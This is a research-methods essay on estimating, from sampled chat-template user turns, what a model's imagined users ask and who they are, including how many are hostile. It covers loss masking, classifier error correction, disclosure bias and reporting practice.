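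A fact may not leave a trace just because it appears in the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify requests from bank customers, and added invented customers with four-digit codes that the model had to include in its answers. They then hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked the right one among all 10,000 possibilities.

When the customer's message contained the code during training, the model learned almost nothing about the code. After 64 appearances, the right code still typically ranked below 4,300th, where chance would put it at about 5,000th. The model had learned to copy from the message, and when the researchers put a different code there, it copied that one. When the researchers removed the code from the message during training, so that the model had to produce it from memory, the right code typically ranked first after 16 appearances.

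This suggests a more specific version of Huang and colleagues' explanation. A model can turn "my daughter" into "your daughter" by copying, but to answer a description of burning pain with "gastritis" it has to supply a new word, so it must learn the link between the two in training. The diagnosis would then leave more of a trace than the patient's gender, even if both appeared in every reply. Nobody has tested this directly, and a memorised code is different from a share of patients.

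### How much masking removes

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) compared the two losses on whole questions instead of shares. They fine-tuned two models on about 5,000 mathematics or coding problems, then asked the models for questions on roughly 400 topics, averaging 100 attempts per topic. The table gives the percentage of training questions that at least one attempt reproduced almost word for word after ordinary fine-tuning.

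| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 0.93% | 2.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 0.61% | 1.90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.19% | 1.84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.19% |

The first column is the baseline, since some matches occur before the model has trained on the data, either by coincidence or because its earlier training included similar problems. Masking removed about half of the increase over that baseline in one case and about 70% in the other three. Looser matches, which only need the same meaning, show the same order in all four cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on OpenMathInstruct, they rose from 0.24% before training to 1.21% after training on answers only and to 4.15% after training on all tokens.

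So masked training makes a model's questions more like the ones in its training set. The effect is small, since 0.61% of 5,000 is about 30 questions. It may come from the answers, because solutions to mathematics problems often repeat the numbers and names in the question. Furukawa and Oprea asked for questions in an ordinary chat message, so the model wrote them as the assistant. Their comparison suggests that masked training indirectly affects what the model knows about its training questions, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would write under the user label.

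*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model can't memorise text unless the training loss includes it. In its comparison on Dolly, a set of instructions, recovering the training queries became infeasible once the developers masked them from the loss. Furukawa and Oprea's results suggest that this claim is too strong.

Results from a hospital study are more mixed. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared only in the summaries, not in the plans the models learned to write. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and had it generate the most likely continuation.

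The smallest Llama model completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but both totals include only 15 different names. The number of different names stayed level or rose slightly in the four models with up to 3 billion parameters and fell in the three larger ones. Fine-tuning made one model more confident about the names in the summaries, but that could simply mean it had adapted to German medical records. How often a name occurred in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

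Together, these experiments suggest that masked training can change the kind of user a model writes more easily than it can teach the model a particular user's details.

### Base models and chat models compared

The most direct way to find out what post-training adds would be to give a base model and its chat version the same user label and compare the messages they write. The chat template's special tokens can make this difficult. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format because it couldn't interpret these tokens, while the post-trained version handled the format normally. The prompts were for assistant replies and the model is small, so the result may not hold for user turns or larger models.

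If it does hold, the model has to learn what the markers mean during post-training before it can write anything sensible after them. But the content could still come from pretraining. A model could learn from fine-tuning that a person's message goes after the user label, and still rely on forum posts for what people ask.

Other developers introduce their markers much earlier. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose chat separator appeared in its pre-training data, which included questions and answers. The model therefore had some ability to chat before post-training began. In such a model, even the link between the template and a user's question can form before post-training.

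Barbero and colleagues started from the opposite case, in which the template first appears in post-training. Prompting with the template should then bring out post-training data. They tested this on OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. For each generated text, they found the most similar post-training example and scored the similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Across 1,000 texts, the average score was 0.892 when the prompt included the user label and 0.857 when it contained only the token that starts a text.

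The label brings the output somewhat closer to the post-training data, but most of the similarity remains without it. This doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from pre-training, because both sets of texts came from the post-trained model. OLMo 2's template begins with that starting token, so the model had seen it in front of conversations too. Running the base model as a third condition would have separated the effects of pre-training and post-training.

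The coin-flip experiment on Claude did include a base model, and the bias towards the assistant's preferred task appeared only after post-training. Training for the assistant's role may even make a model worse at writing as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, models trained to imitate users did better overall when they started from a base model rather than an instruction-tuned one.

### What an auditor needs to know first

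An auditor most needs to know whether the loss covered user tokens at each stage of training. If it did during fine-tuning, the share of women or programmers among the imagined users is reasonable evidence about the fine-tuning data, provided the sampling is right. In one of Huang and colleagues' checks, on a dataset with 70% women, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the estimated share of women from 70% to 87%.

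If the developer masked the user's words, the same count could come almost entirely from earlier training, as it did for Llama-1. The count is more useful for things that also show up in the answers, such as a question's subject, than for things only the user would mention. For example, a model trained this way that writes many programming questions has probably learned from many programming answers. But if most of the users it imagines seem to be women, that may not be evidence of anything about its post-training.

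An auditor also has to consider the stages before post-training and any earlier kinds of data mixed into it. Curated questions in mid-training can shape the imagined user even if all later stages mask user questions. Such users would still reflect the developer's choices, but not the post-training data. Post-training can also include pre-training text, which made up 15% of the fine-tuning mix for ufakzeka-1, so the stage in which a text was used doesn't always show what kind of text it is.

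Comparing a chat model with its base model can make up for some missing documentation. If 66% of the chat model's imagined users are women, and 64% of the base model's are, the 66% is not evidence that post-training favoured women. A large difference would show that something changed after pre-training, although under masking, training on the answers might have caused the change. Meta has released the base version of Llama 3 alongside its chat versions, so outsiders can make this comparison for the model that Xu and colleagues sampled. If the base model can't handle the chat template, they would have to give both versions the same plain-text opening, then check separately how much the chat version's users change when the template is added back.

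## How samples are turned into shares of users

Finding that 66% of a chat model's imagined users are women requires sampling user turns, labelling each one and counting the labels. Labelling errors can change the result a great deal. For a rare group such as hostile users, a classifier's false positives can easily outnumber the real cases.

### The basic estimate

The researcher labels each sampled turn 1 if its apparent author has the property in question, 0 if not, and "undecidable" if the text doesn't settle it. The estimate ignores the undecidable turns:

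$$\hat r=\frac{\text{turns labelled 1}}{\text{turns labelled 1}+\text{turns labelled 0}}$$

If 300 of 2,000 turns seem to come from women, 200 from men and the rest give no clue, the estimated share of women is 60%.

Huang and colleagues averaged this estimate over their three openings. For Llama-3 trained on all tokens, with a true share of 50%, the openings individually gave average errors of 1.5, 2.2 and 5.2 percentage points, while the combined estimate was off by 1.3 points. No single opening worked best for all three models.

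Random sampling adds an error of its own. With *n* decided turns, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

For a share of 3% and 10,000 turns, the margin of error is 0.33 percentage points. Drawing more samples is easy and shrinks this margin, but it doesn't reduce the errors described below.

### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of 10,000 imagined users as hostile. It catches 90% of hostile turns, which is its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, its *false-positive rate*. If *h* is the true hostile share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the flagged share *p* is

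$$p=s\,h+f\,(1-h)\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.03-0.02}{0.90-0.02}\approx 1.1\%$$

About 114 of the 10,000 turns are therefore hostile. The classifier catches 102 of them and also flags 198 harmless turns, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it when one language model grades another's answers. They point out that the raw count is too high when the property is rare and too low when it is common. For the classifier above, the raw count would be too high for any hostile share below one-sixth (about 17%) and too low for any share above it.

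Sampling alone gives the corrected share a margin of about 0.4 points, slightly more than before the correction because the formula divides by 0.88. That assumes the researcher knows the error rates exactly. The table shows the corrected share for other false-positive rates, with the flagged share still at 3% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Corrected hostile share |
|---|---|
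| 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3.0% | 0% |

Half a point either way in the false-positive rate changes the answer by about half. People have to measure that rate by checking turns by hand, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this step in the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-h)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+h^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

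Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of harmless and hostile turns that people have checked. If they have checked 500 harmless and 100 hostile turns, the margin on the 1.1% grows from 0.4 points to 1.4, so the data would be compatible with no hostile users. More than 90% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate. Sampling even a million turns would therefore leave the margin at 1.4 points, but checking 10,000 harmless turns would reduce it to 0.5.

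For a group this rare, the classifier may not be worth using in this way. If people can label 1,000 turns, they could read 1,000 random ones and count the hostile users, which gives a margin of about 0.7 points. Using the same number of labels to measure the classifier's error rates gives a margin of about 1.1 points, even with the best split of roughly 41 harmless turns for each hostile one. Lee and colleagues show that an accurate classifier can beat hand labelling alone, but its advantage is greatest for shares near 50%.

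The classifier works better as a filter. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, where such cases make up about one in a thousand. At that level, according to the study, any false-positive rate that isn't close to zero makes the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

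For the imagined users, someone could read all 300 flagged turns and find the 102 hostile ones, which puts their share of this sample at 1.0% or more. They could then read 700 of the unflagged turns to look for hostile users the classifier had missed. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that hostile users made up no more than about 0.4% of the unflagged turns. This takes 1,000 labels and gives a much narrower range than either of the other methods.

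A classifier that misses most hostile users makes their share look too small. If it catches a fifth of hostile turns and never flags a harmless one, a flagged share of 1% means 5% of the users are hostile. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language models as judges of customer-service-style transactions, and in its main batch the judge flagged no defects. The correction can't recover missed cases from a count of zero. A low flag rate is evidence that few users are hostile only if the researcher has measured the classifier's sensitivity.

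### What a flag means

A classifier can apply its own definition perfectly and still not count what the researcher wants to count. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's safety classifier, on a million questions that a language model had written from web documents. It flagged 4.32% of them. Most of these, 3.60% of all the questions, were in the category "Specialized Advice", which covers subjects such as medicine, law and finance. No other category exceeded 0.2%.

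Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may need a careful answer but isn't trying to misuse the model. If all the questions flagged for specialised advice are harmless, at most 0.72% of the questions are hostile, about a sixth of the headline figure. The percentages don't describe any model's user prior, because the questions don't come from a bare chat template and the researchers had filtered them for quality.

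Correcting for classifier error can remove this problem only if the people labelling the check set judge whether a user seeks harmful help or tries to make the model break its rules. If they only confirm that a turn belongs in one of the classifier's risk categories, the corrected figure will still be a count of risky topics.

### Users who don't reveal the answer

Dropping the undecidable turns is safe only if all kinds of users are equally likely to reveal the property. Suppose half of 10,000 imagined users are women, and women reveal their gender in 6% of turns while men do so in 3%. The labelled turns then contain 300 women and 150 men. The estimate is therefore 67% women, with a sampling margin of 4.4 points, so the interval excludes the true share of 50%.

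More samples only make the wrong answer look more precise. The bias depends on the ratio between the two disclosure rates:

$$\frac{\text{women counted}}{\text{men counted}}=\frac{\text{women}}{\text{men}}\times\frac{\text{women's disclosure rate}}{\text{men's disclosure rate}}$$

Disclosure rates of 60% and 30% would give the same 67%. But the share of undecidable turns shows how large the error could be. In the example, 3% of all turns clearly come from women and 1.5% from men, so without any assumption about the rest, the share of women could be anywhere from 3% to 98.5%.

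Medical questions are especially likely to have this problem because some conditions reveal the patient's gender. Huang and colleagues searched real patients' messages for words such as "pregnant", "ovary" and "son", then had GPT-4o label the results. This gave them 19,206 female and 10,585 male patients, or 64% female. More women may have used the service, or women's messages may have contained the search words more often.

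The accurate estimates don't settle how serious the problem is. Before training the models, the researchers removed every conversation in which the patient's gender was unclear, so every patient in the training data had revealed their gender. Most of the users a commercial model learns from don't mention theirs.

Comparisons between models can still be useful. If the disclosure rates are the same in two models, the bias multiplies the ratio of women to men by the same factor in both. A ratio of 2:1 in a chat model and 1:1 in its base model would then mean that the true ratio had doubled, even though neither measured ratio is reliable alone. The disclosure rates may differ, however, if post-training makes the imagined users write shorter or more formal messages.

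Hostile users have a reason to hide what they want. A question about opening a locked car could come from its owner or from a thief, and a careful labeller would mark it undecidable. Dropping such questions removes the hostile users who hide their intentions and keeps the obvious ones, so the estimated share of hostile users will probably be too low. A question's topic is much easier to measure, since almost every message has one.

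### Many categories at once

The same correction works for a longer list of categories, such as programming, health, law and fiction. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *LLMSurgeon* to estimate what a model's pre-training data contained. They first run a classifier on texts whose categories they know and record its typical mistakes in a table called a confusion matrix. Entry *C<sub>ij</sub>* is the average probability the classifier gives category *j* for texts that belong to category *i*.

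They then classify texts written by the model under study and average the probabilities into a list *p̄*. If the true shares are π, this average should be close to

$$\bar p_j\approx\sum_i \pi_i\,C_{ij}$$

The method looks for the shares that would best explain the average, requiring that they are not negative and add up to 1:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \lVert C^{\top}\pi-\bar p\rVert^2$$

With only two categories, hostile and harmless, this gives the same result as the earlier formula if that result is between 0 and 100%.

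Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models whose developers had published the make-up of their pre-training data. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the published shares α:

$$\text{overlap}=1-\tfrac12\sum_k|\alpha_k-\hat\pi_k|$$

The overlap was 94% for OLMo-1B, with six categories, but only 30% for StarCoder, a code model with 87 programming languages. The three models with 17 categories had overlaps between 62% and 66%.

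The high score for OLMo-1B hides large errors in the small categories.

| Source of text | Published share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| GitHub | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| arXiv papers | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The estimate for Wikipedia is about 20 times too high, and the estimate for Stack Exchange is about 36 times too low. Web pages dominate the score so much that an estimate of 100% web pages would have had an 81% overlap. The method would therefore be better for finding out whether programming is a model's main topic than for measuring the share of a hostile minority of users.

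Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier rather than the correction. Without the correction, the overlap was 93% for OLMo-1B and 26% for StarCoder. The correction helps little when categories resemble each other, because many combinations of shares then fit the data almost equally well. For StarCoder, the method estimated Java's share at 0% instead of 13% and Python's at 27% instead of 9%.

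If a classifier labels 55% of C programs and 45% of C++ programs as C, a one-point error in its average output becomes a ten-point error in the estimated share. Luo and colleagues got a similar result when they split web pages into two overlapping collections, which reduced the overlap for OLMo-1B from 94% to 20%. User categories such as "student" and "programmer" may be just as hard to separate, since many students ask about programming.

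In their closest experiment to counting hostile users, they trained small GPT-2 models on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection used to test whether models produce toxic language. The method estimated these shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. It ranked the models correctly, which could help an auditor decide which one to examine first, but it overestimated the smallest share by more than half.

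Prompts that asked for an explanation also changed the overlap, reducing it to 23% for OLMo-1B but raising it from 79% to 92% for another model, Amber. All of these tests measured broad types of pre-training text, not types of users. Luo and colleagues warn that the method may work less well after extensive post-training, and it can't discover a category that isn't on the list.

### When imagined attackers don't write like real ones

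These corrections work only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the imagined turns as on the texts used to measure its error rates. This is likely under *label shift*, the assumption that the shares of categories differ between two collections while the text within each category stays alike. The two collections can then contain very different shares of hostile users without biasing the estimate. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true share was 50% in the test data and varied between 25% and 75% in the hand-labelled data.

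The assumption fails if the imagined attackers write differently from real ones. A real attacker might paste in a long story to trick the model, while an imagined one politely asks for a phishing email. Suppose 5% of the imagined users are hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of real attacks but only 60% of imagined ones, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns. It will flag 4.9% of the turns, and the correction will lower that estimate to 3.3%.

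Odd harmless turns can cause the opposite error. A model may mistakenly write a user turn in the assistant's voice and talk about refusing dangerous requests. If such turns raise the false-positive rate from 2% to 4%, hostile users will seem to make up 2.3% of a sample that has none.

If a classifier is assumed to flag 2% of harmless turns but flags only 1% of a large sample, the formula gives an impossible negative share, so at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong. Many failures are less obvious, so it is safer to hand-label a random selection of the imagined turns. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives similar advice for content on online platforms. Error rates measured on whatever texts are available can be wrong for the imagined turns, because classifiers may be much less accurate on some kinds of content than others.

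Comparing models requires measuring the judge's error rates separately on each one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure those rates on one model and reuse them for another. The correction for judge error divides by *J*, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a small *J* magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates, in proportion to 1/*J*.

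In a test on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions could even lead to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. An auditor who compares the share of imagined users who are hostile before and after post-training could make the same mistake, since post-training may change how those users write as well as how many there are.

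Careful labelling corrects the count of imagined attackers, but it doesn't make them resemble real ones. If 1% of a model's imagined users are hostile, the share of hostile users in the training prompts could be higher or lower.

### Models that sample too narrowly

All of these estimates treat each message as a draw from a distribution worth measuring. There is strong evidence that post-training makes the distribution of the assistant's answers too narrow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they asked it to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, it always answered "A".

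Jang and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the requested shares and the actual ones, which equals 1 minus the overlap score above. For the open model OLMo 2, the average distance rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 with additional training on code had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one.

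A narrower distribution would probably make rare users even rarer. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained on data with 30% women. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the estimated share of women fell from 36% to 20%. When the true share was 70%, the same change raised the estimate, so the smaller group shrank in both cases. Raising the temperature may not undo the effect of post-training. For some of the requests that Jang and colleagues tested, a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o allows at most 2.

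*Paraphrasing the prompt* works better. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-survey questions as 100 different people and compared the answers with Pew Research Center surveys. Varying the wording, the order of the options and the position of the personal description reduced the distance between the two sets of results from 0.46 to 0.36. In a separate test with open-ended questions and four open models, paraphrasing alone increased the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, by 0.98 nats, roughly the effect of having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference.

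Asking for the whole distribution at once worked better still in the survey test, with a distance of 0.22. But asking a chat model what share of its users are women probably won't reveal its training data. When Huang and colleagues tried this on models that had learned from both sides of the medical conversations, the answers were off by 16 to 23 points at true shares of 30% and 70%. Sampling patients from the same models gave errors of about 3 points or less. A model may have learned a lot about public opinion without being able to report what was in its own training set.

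### Does the narrowing reach user turns?

Post-training usually rewards only the assistant's words, so the user's side might keep more of its original variety. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers some support for this. Five chat models took part in conversations, and the entropy of their next-token predictions was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. However, a small Qwen model had written the user's turns, and chat models are generally less certain about text they didn't write.

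Another of their experiments avoids that problem by presenting the same answers, written by several models, to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as either assistant turns or user turns. The Instruct model's predictions were more certain for assistant turns, even when other models had written the answers. The base model showed only a modest difference.

The boundary between the assistant's and user's positions may not hold through all of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 was more certain about its own text than about other models' text, but only in the assistant's position. After preference optimisation, this difference also appeared in the user's position, and reinforcement learning increased it. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by placing answers under the user label, rather than having the models write first messages. The result shows that later training can affect predictions in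 a user turn, but not that it makes the imagined users less varied.

A direct test would sample first messages from the same model after each stage and compare the number of topics and the size of the rare groups. Paraphrasing is less helpful here because the bare template contains no instruction to rephrase. Adding opening words would make the messages more varied but also change what the users ask about. More variety helps only if it brings the sample closer to the distribution the researcher wants to measure.

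Training can also shift a share without making the output narrower. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) took Llama-1 models trained on data in which 30%, 50% or 70% of patients were female. Without changing that data, they trained the models further so that women would make up 50% of the patients in their output. The average error in estimating the original share from samples rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 with preference optimisation and 13.6 with reinforcement learning. Neither result is better than always guessing 50%. The quality of the models' medical answers hardly changed.

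Using four openings that the training hadn't used partly got around this, with errors of 11.7 and 7.6 points. The experiment rewarded the text of the imagined patients directly, which ordinary post-training doesn't do. But it shows that a developer could hide the make-up of its data from this kind of audit, and that using several openings makes this harder.

### What to report

A percentage from one set of settings isn't enough to judge an estimate. A researcher should choose the main settings before looking at the results, then repeat the measurement with other settings. The table lists suggested basic checks.

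| What to vary | Possible settings | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7, 1 and 1.2, with top-p at 1 | The share depends on how strongly the software favours likely tokens |
| Random seed | Five batches of 2,000 turns | The batches aren't independent samples of the same distribution |
| Template | The official template with and without its default system message, and a plain "User:" label | The imagined users depend on the wording around them |
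| Classifier | Two classifiers with different training data | The categories or the error rates are unreliable |

Some variation between batches is normal. If the classifier flags 3% of turns on average, most batches of 2,000 should fall between about 2.2% and 3.8%. Results from different temperatures or templates should be reported separately, because averaging them would combine measurements of different things. The main estimate should use a temperature of 1.

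The report should give the total number of turns and how many were malformed, undecidable or flagged. For each model and classifier, it should include the sensitivity and false-positive rate on hand-labelled turns from that model. Fiedler also recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. The interval around the final share should include the uncertainty in these error rates, as Lee and colleagues' formula does.

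For the example at the start, a useful result might read: "The classifier flagged 300 of 10,000 turns, and we estimate that 1.1% were hostile, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.5%. Across the other temperatures and templates, the estimate ranged from 0.4% to 1.9%." Readers need both ranges because the 95% interval covers only chance and labelling error at the main settings. The range from 0.4% to 1.9% is invented for illustration.

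## What imagined users ask, who they are and how many are hostile

Few researchers have measured the content of the messages that chat models write from a bare template. The main source is still the Llama 3 collection. Xu and colleagues built it as training data, so they described the messages mainly to show that the collection was varied and safe. Their figures cover what the imagined users ask for and how much of the material might be harmful, but not the users' age, gender or country.

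### What they ask for

Xu and colleagues had the smaller Llama 3 model sort the larger model's 1 million messages by task. More than half were requests for information. The next most common tasks were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The smaller model's own 3 million messages had a similar mix, but with less creative writing.

These labels describe the task rather than the subject, so a question about sorting a list in Python and one about a sore knee both count as seeking information. Xu and colleagues write that the mix matches what people ask for, citing the benchmark AlpacaEval, but they give no figures for real users. They had a Qwen model repeat the ratings of quality and difficulty but not the task labels, so it is unclear how accurate those labels are.

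Kwon and Zou provide better figures on subjects, although their 256,000 texts are continuations of short openings without a chat template, not user turns. They had 16 models write 16,000 texts each from 36 openings in six styles, ranging from "Let's break this down." to bare punctuation marks. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then assigned each text a subject, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty of the programming texts.

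| Model family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's texts were spread much more widely across subjects, and the most common, literature, made up only 9.1%. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training data contained many of them.

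The differences between families seem reliable, but the exact percentages are less certain. Kwon and Zou had two other models label 32,768 of the texts again. All three labellers agreed on the subject of only 63%, partly because many texts combine two subjects, but each put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts in mathematics or programming. They also used a top-p of 0.9 to generate the texts, which probably made rare subjects look rarer.

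The study included no base models, so it can't show which stage of training produced these differences. But within every family except DeepSeek, the models had very similar mixes of subjects. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to reason at length and one to answer directly, had a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical. That difference in post-training apparently had little effect on the subjects, at least without a chat template.

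A model may also perform well on a subject it rarely writes about. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of the four families, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Similarly, a model could have been trained on many harmful requests and still rarely write one.

Some samples may not describe users. In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris generated 10 million samples from gpt-oss-20b, and they hardly resembled chats. If many of them are technical problems, they may reflect reinforcement learning exercises more than anything a user would type, and a count of their subjects would then describe those exercises.

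### Who they are

Nobody appears to have published counts of imagined chat users by gender, age, country, language or occupation. The closest measurement is the share of women among the imagined patients in Huang and colleagues' study, but the models that imagined them had just been trained on medical conversations and were continuing openings addressed to a doctor.

Xu and colleagues have released user messages generated by versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, with between half a million and 3 million from each model. Someone could make a first count from these messages and compare the users imagined by models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft.

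Language would be the easiest property to count, since almost every message is written in one. The other properties can be counted only when the imagined users disclose them. Each Llama 3 model wrote 300,000 messages at a temperature and top-p of 1. If 2% of them revealed the user's gender, a researcher would have 6,000 usable messages and a sampling margin of at most 1.3 percentage points. Bias would be a bigger problem than sampling error, because some groups may disclose more than others.

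Data on real users with known demographics would make such a count easier to interpret. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs real conversations with information about the participants. They are disproportionately aged 18 to 34 and likely to have a degree, as is broadly true of frequent generative AI users. A researcher could train a classifier to guess age from the participants' messages and then run it on imagined ones, but this would work only if imagined users write like real users of the same age.

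### How many are hostile

Xu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier, on both Llama 3 collections, and it flagged less than 1% of each.

| Category | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 0.636% | 0.446% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.073% | 0.049% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| Intellectual property | 0.026% | 0.074% |
| Privacy | 0.022% | 0.015% |
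| Everything else | 0.078% | 0.055% |
| **Total** | **0.873%** | **0.653%** |

Most of the flags are for specialised advice, as they were for the questions that Zhu and colleagues tested, and this category usually has little to do with hostility. In all other categories combined, the classifier flagged 0.24% of the smaller model's collection and 0.21% of the larger one's.

Even these figures don't measure the share of users who are hostile, because a flag could refer to either the user's message or the model's answer. Xu and colleagues also don't report the classifier's error rates on these messages. Most of the messages were sampled at temperatures above 1 or with top-p below 1.

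The low figures still limit how common hostile users could be. If 5% of the smaller model's imagined users were hostile, the classifier would have caught fewer than one in five of them, even if every flag were correct, including those for specialised advice. If none of the flags for specialised advice involved a hostile user, it would have caught fewer than one in 20. A classifier could perform that badly on unfamiliar text, but hand-labelling a few thousand random messages would probably reveal it.

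### Comparison with training prompts

Meta hasn't published Llama 3's post-training prompts, so outsiders can't check whether hostile prompts were equally rare among them. Some other developers have published theirs, but a mixture's share of safety data is not the same as its share of hostile prompts.

Safety data often includes harmless requests so that models learn to tell them from harmful ones. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items for a tool that moderates chats. The set includes harmful and harmless requests, and some of each are worded like attempts to trick a model. Safety tests have a similar mix. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open post-training recipe, evaluates its models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe. A safe one might ask how to kill a frozen computer program.

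Suppose safety data makes up 10% of a training mixture and half of that data is harmless. If a model reproduced the mixture perfectly, 5% of the users it imagined would be hostile. An accurate classifier would flag that 5%, but one that relied on alarming words might also flag most of the harmless safety requests, bringing the total to nearly 10%. Neither figure would show how many attackers the developer expected, because developers can include as many harmful prompts as they need to teach refusals.

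OLMo 2 offers the best opportunity for a direct check because its full post-training data is public. Barbero and colleagues sampled 1 million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version, starting from the bare template, and compared them with the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. They looked for the closest match to each text but didn't compare the shares of different subjects or of hostile prompts. No one seems to have published such a comparison for a general chat model, although running the same classifier on both collections would be enough for a first attempt.

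Their results suggest that the shares would differ. The samples came much closer to some training examples than to others, and they came closer when the collection had many versions of the same problem. A few hundred unusual attacks might therefore barely show up in the samples, while thousands of variations on one arithmetic problem would be easy to find.

A second experiment supports this. Barbero and colleagues trained one model on the original examples and another on about 930,000 sampled ones. The second did about as well on most benchmarks but scored 50.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 66.2% for the first. The researchers suspect that the samples contained too few examples of that skill. They had also filtered the samples with Gemini 2.5, which may have removed some of the missing examples.

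### Comparison with real conversations

A separate comparison with real conversations can show whether the imagined users resemble a model's customers. WildChat is the obvious public collection to use, but its main version covers only April 2023 to May 2024.

In OpenAI's study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), five recent OpenAI models rewrote the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A judge model checked the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as invented facts or help with crime, and the researchers compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's actual traffic.

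The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They were much less accurate for behaviours associated with longer tasks and tools, which WildChat mostly lacks. The study measured the assistant's failures, so it doesn't show how well WildChat reflects the share of hostile users. But it suggests that small differences from WildChat are weak evidence. If 0.2% of a model's imagined users and 0.5% of WildChat's users were hostile, the gap could easily come from WildChat itself.

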